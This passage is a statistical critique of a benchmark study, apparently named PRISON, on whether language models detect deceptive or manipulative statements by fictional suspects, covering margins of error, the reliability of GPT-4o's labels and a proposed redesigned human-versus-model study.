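√(0.731 × 0.269 / 2,000) = 0.0099,

and a 95% margin of about 2 points either way. A claim about other sentences from the benchmark needs the case-level standard error instead. If the share of correct answers varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.25, that is

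0.25 / √20 = 0.056,

and the margin is about 11 points. The human score could then plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 84%. The 0.25 is a guess, because the study doesn't report scores for each case. The margin would be wider still if several of the sentences came from the same scene.

The small sample is probably not the main problem with the comparison, though. If the difference between people and models has a standard deviation of 40 points across the cases, the margin of error on the 30.6-point gap is about 18 points, so the gap would still be clearly above zero. Adding more cases in the same format would mostly have narrowed that margin, and the comparison would still be doubtful.

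### The check on GPT-4o's labels

Every score in the study measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so how meaningful the scores are depends largely on whether those labels are accurate. Two trained annotators checked the labels for 6,000 sentences and agreed with each other on 95.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.65.

These two figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened. From the formula for kappa, the agreement expected by chance is

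(0.959 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.883.

Chance agreement is this high only if each annotator gave nearly all the sentences the same answer, which here was approval. If they rejected labels equally often, each rejected about 6%. They disagreed on 246 sentences, both rejected the labels for about 250, and both approved the labels for the remaining 5,500 or so. When one annotator rejected a label, the other also rejected it about two thirds of the time.

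So at least one annotator objected to about 500 of the 6,000 sentences, or 8%, which is a respectable result for GPT-4o. But the 95.9% agreement on its own is very weak evidence that the annotators checked carefully, because an annotator who approved every sentence without reading it would have agreed with the other about 94% of the time.

The annotators were also approving or rejecting GPT-4o's labels, not writing their own. People tend to accept a plausible label when they see one, and a trait missing from GPT-4o's labels is easy for a checker to miss too. If the annotators had labelled the sentences from scratch, they might have disagreed with GPT-4o, and with each other, much more often. The true error rate could therefore be well above 8%.

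GPT-4o was also one of the eight models under test, and it had the highest detection score, at 54%. It may be the best of the eight at detection, but it may also apply standards similar to the labeller's, such as how much pressure counts as manipulation. The models didn't all judge the same material, with sentence counts ranging from 681 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2,537 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so their ranking can't show why GPT-4o scored highest.

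### What the user study does support

If the named trait was present in about half of the cases, participants did better than guessing, since even the wider interval, from 62% to 84%, excludes 50%. The restricted view would then contain some information about the labels. It might have contained none, because the thoughts were hidden and the suspect was fictional.

"Fully solvable" is a much stronger claim. If the restricted view contained everything necessary, we would expect careful people to agree with the labels nearly always. Participants were wrong 27% of the time, and without a full-view group we can't tell how many of those errors came from missing facts.

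There is also decent evidence, independent of the user study, that the models performed poorly at detection under the conditions they had. In the main test they caught only 33% of the false statements that GPT-4o had labelled, and about half of the false statements they reported matched a label. But the models had to apply a criterion they couldn't check, so these figures reflect both the models and the prompt. The eight models also date from 2022 to early 2025, so even a sound comparison would not describe the systems in use in late 2026.

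### A repaired version

The easiest repair needs no new participants. Researchers could give the models the original 20 cases with the exact question and definitions that people had, and no mention of thoughts, then publish the base rate and the score on every case. This would take an afternoon and show how much of the 30.6 points remains. Running the old prompt as well would show how much the impossible criterion lowers a model's score.

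Testing whether the restricted view is sufficient requires a new study. Every judge, human or model, would answer the same question about one named trait, such as "Is Mary deliberately saying something false? Answer yes, no or cannot tell." The trait's definition would require intent, which judges would have to infer from the information available to them.

**Cases.** The study would use 200 sentences, 40 for each trait, with the trait present in half. They would come from 100 scenes, each supplying one sentence with the trait and one without. The scenes would be newly written so that no participant knows them from a film. The sentences without the trait should be ones a detective might reasonably suspect, because something like a remark about the weather would be too easy.

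To produce the reference answers, two people would separately label each sentence from the full view, without seeing any model's label, and a third person would settle disagreements. No model under test would be used at any stage of this process.

The study would randomly assign participants to three groups, and no one would see more than one version of a scene. Each model would judge all three versions of a scene, each in a separate conversation.

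| Group | What they see | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted view | The detective's background and the suspect's words | How well people do in *PRISON*'s own condition |
| Events added | The same, plus what the suspect did | How much the missing events matter |
| Full view | The same, plus the suspect's thoughts | How much hidden intentions matter, and whether the labels are sound |

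With ten answers per sentence in each group, the study needs 6,000 answers, three times as many as the original. If each person judges 12 sentences at two minutes each, the study needs 500 people and 200 hours of work. Wu and colleagues paid $2 for 10 to 15 minutes, or $8 to $12 an hour. At $10 an hour, the new study would cost about $2,000 before platform fees, and somewhat more if the full view takes longer to read. The attention checks would include obvious "no" cases as well as obvious "yes" cases.

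Two sentences from one scene are not fully independent. If the correlation between their scores is 0.2, the 200 sentences carry as much information as 200 / 1.2, or about 167, independent ones. The margin on the human average then falls from 11 points to about 4, assuming scores vary between cases as much as before. With a standard deviation of 0.4 again, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 9 points between people and a model.

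The analysis would report as its main result the average score of individual people and each model's average score over several runs. It would report missed traits and false alarms separately, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes. The main comparison would use forced-choice scores, so a person or model that answers "cannot tell" would also have to say which verdict is more likely.

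Suppose people then score 73% with the restricted view, 80% with the events added and 92% with the full view, while a model scores 69%, 79% and 93%. The model would be about as good as people in every condition, since the differences between them are too small for the study to detect reliably. People's scores rise by 7 points when the events are added and by another 12 when the thoughts are added, so the detective's view lacks information that people can use. The 8% of answers that people still get wrong with the full view would suggest carelessness or bad labels. If instead people scored 92% in all three groups while the model rose from 69% to 93%, Wu and colleagues would have been largely right about both the task and the models.

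Before recruiting anyone, researchers would run one more test. Because each suspect's thoughts are a separate piece of text, a writer can replace them without changing anything the detective sees. For example, when Mary says she can't recall where the kit went, her thoughts could show either that she has hidden it or that she has honestly forgotten. If independent readers find both versions realistic, the detective's view of that scene is insufficient. Adding one fact, such as a camera recording of Mary putting the kit in her bag ten minutes before the detective asked, could make it sufficient. Several writers should try to replace the thoughts in this way for every sentence in which the trait is present. The share for which they succeed is a minimum estimate of how often the detective's view is insufficient, and the original study has no such estimate.
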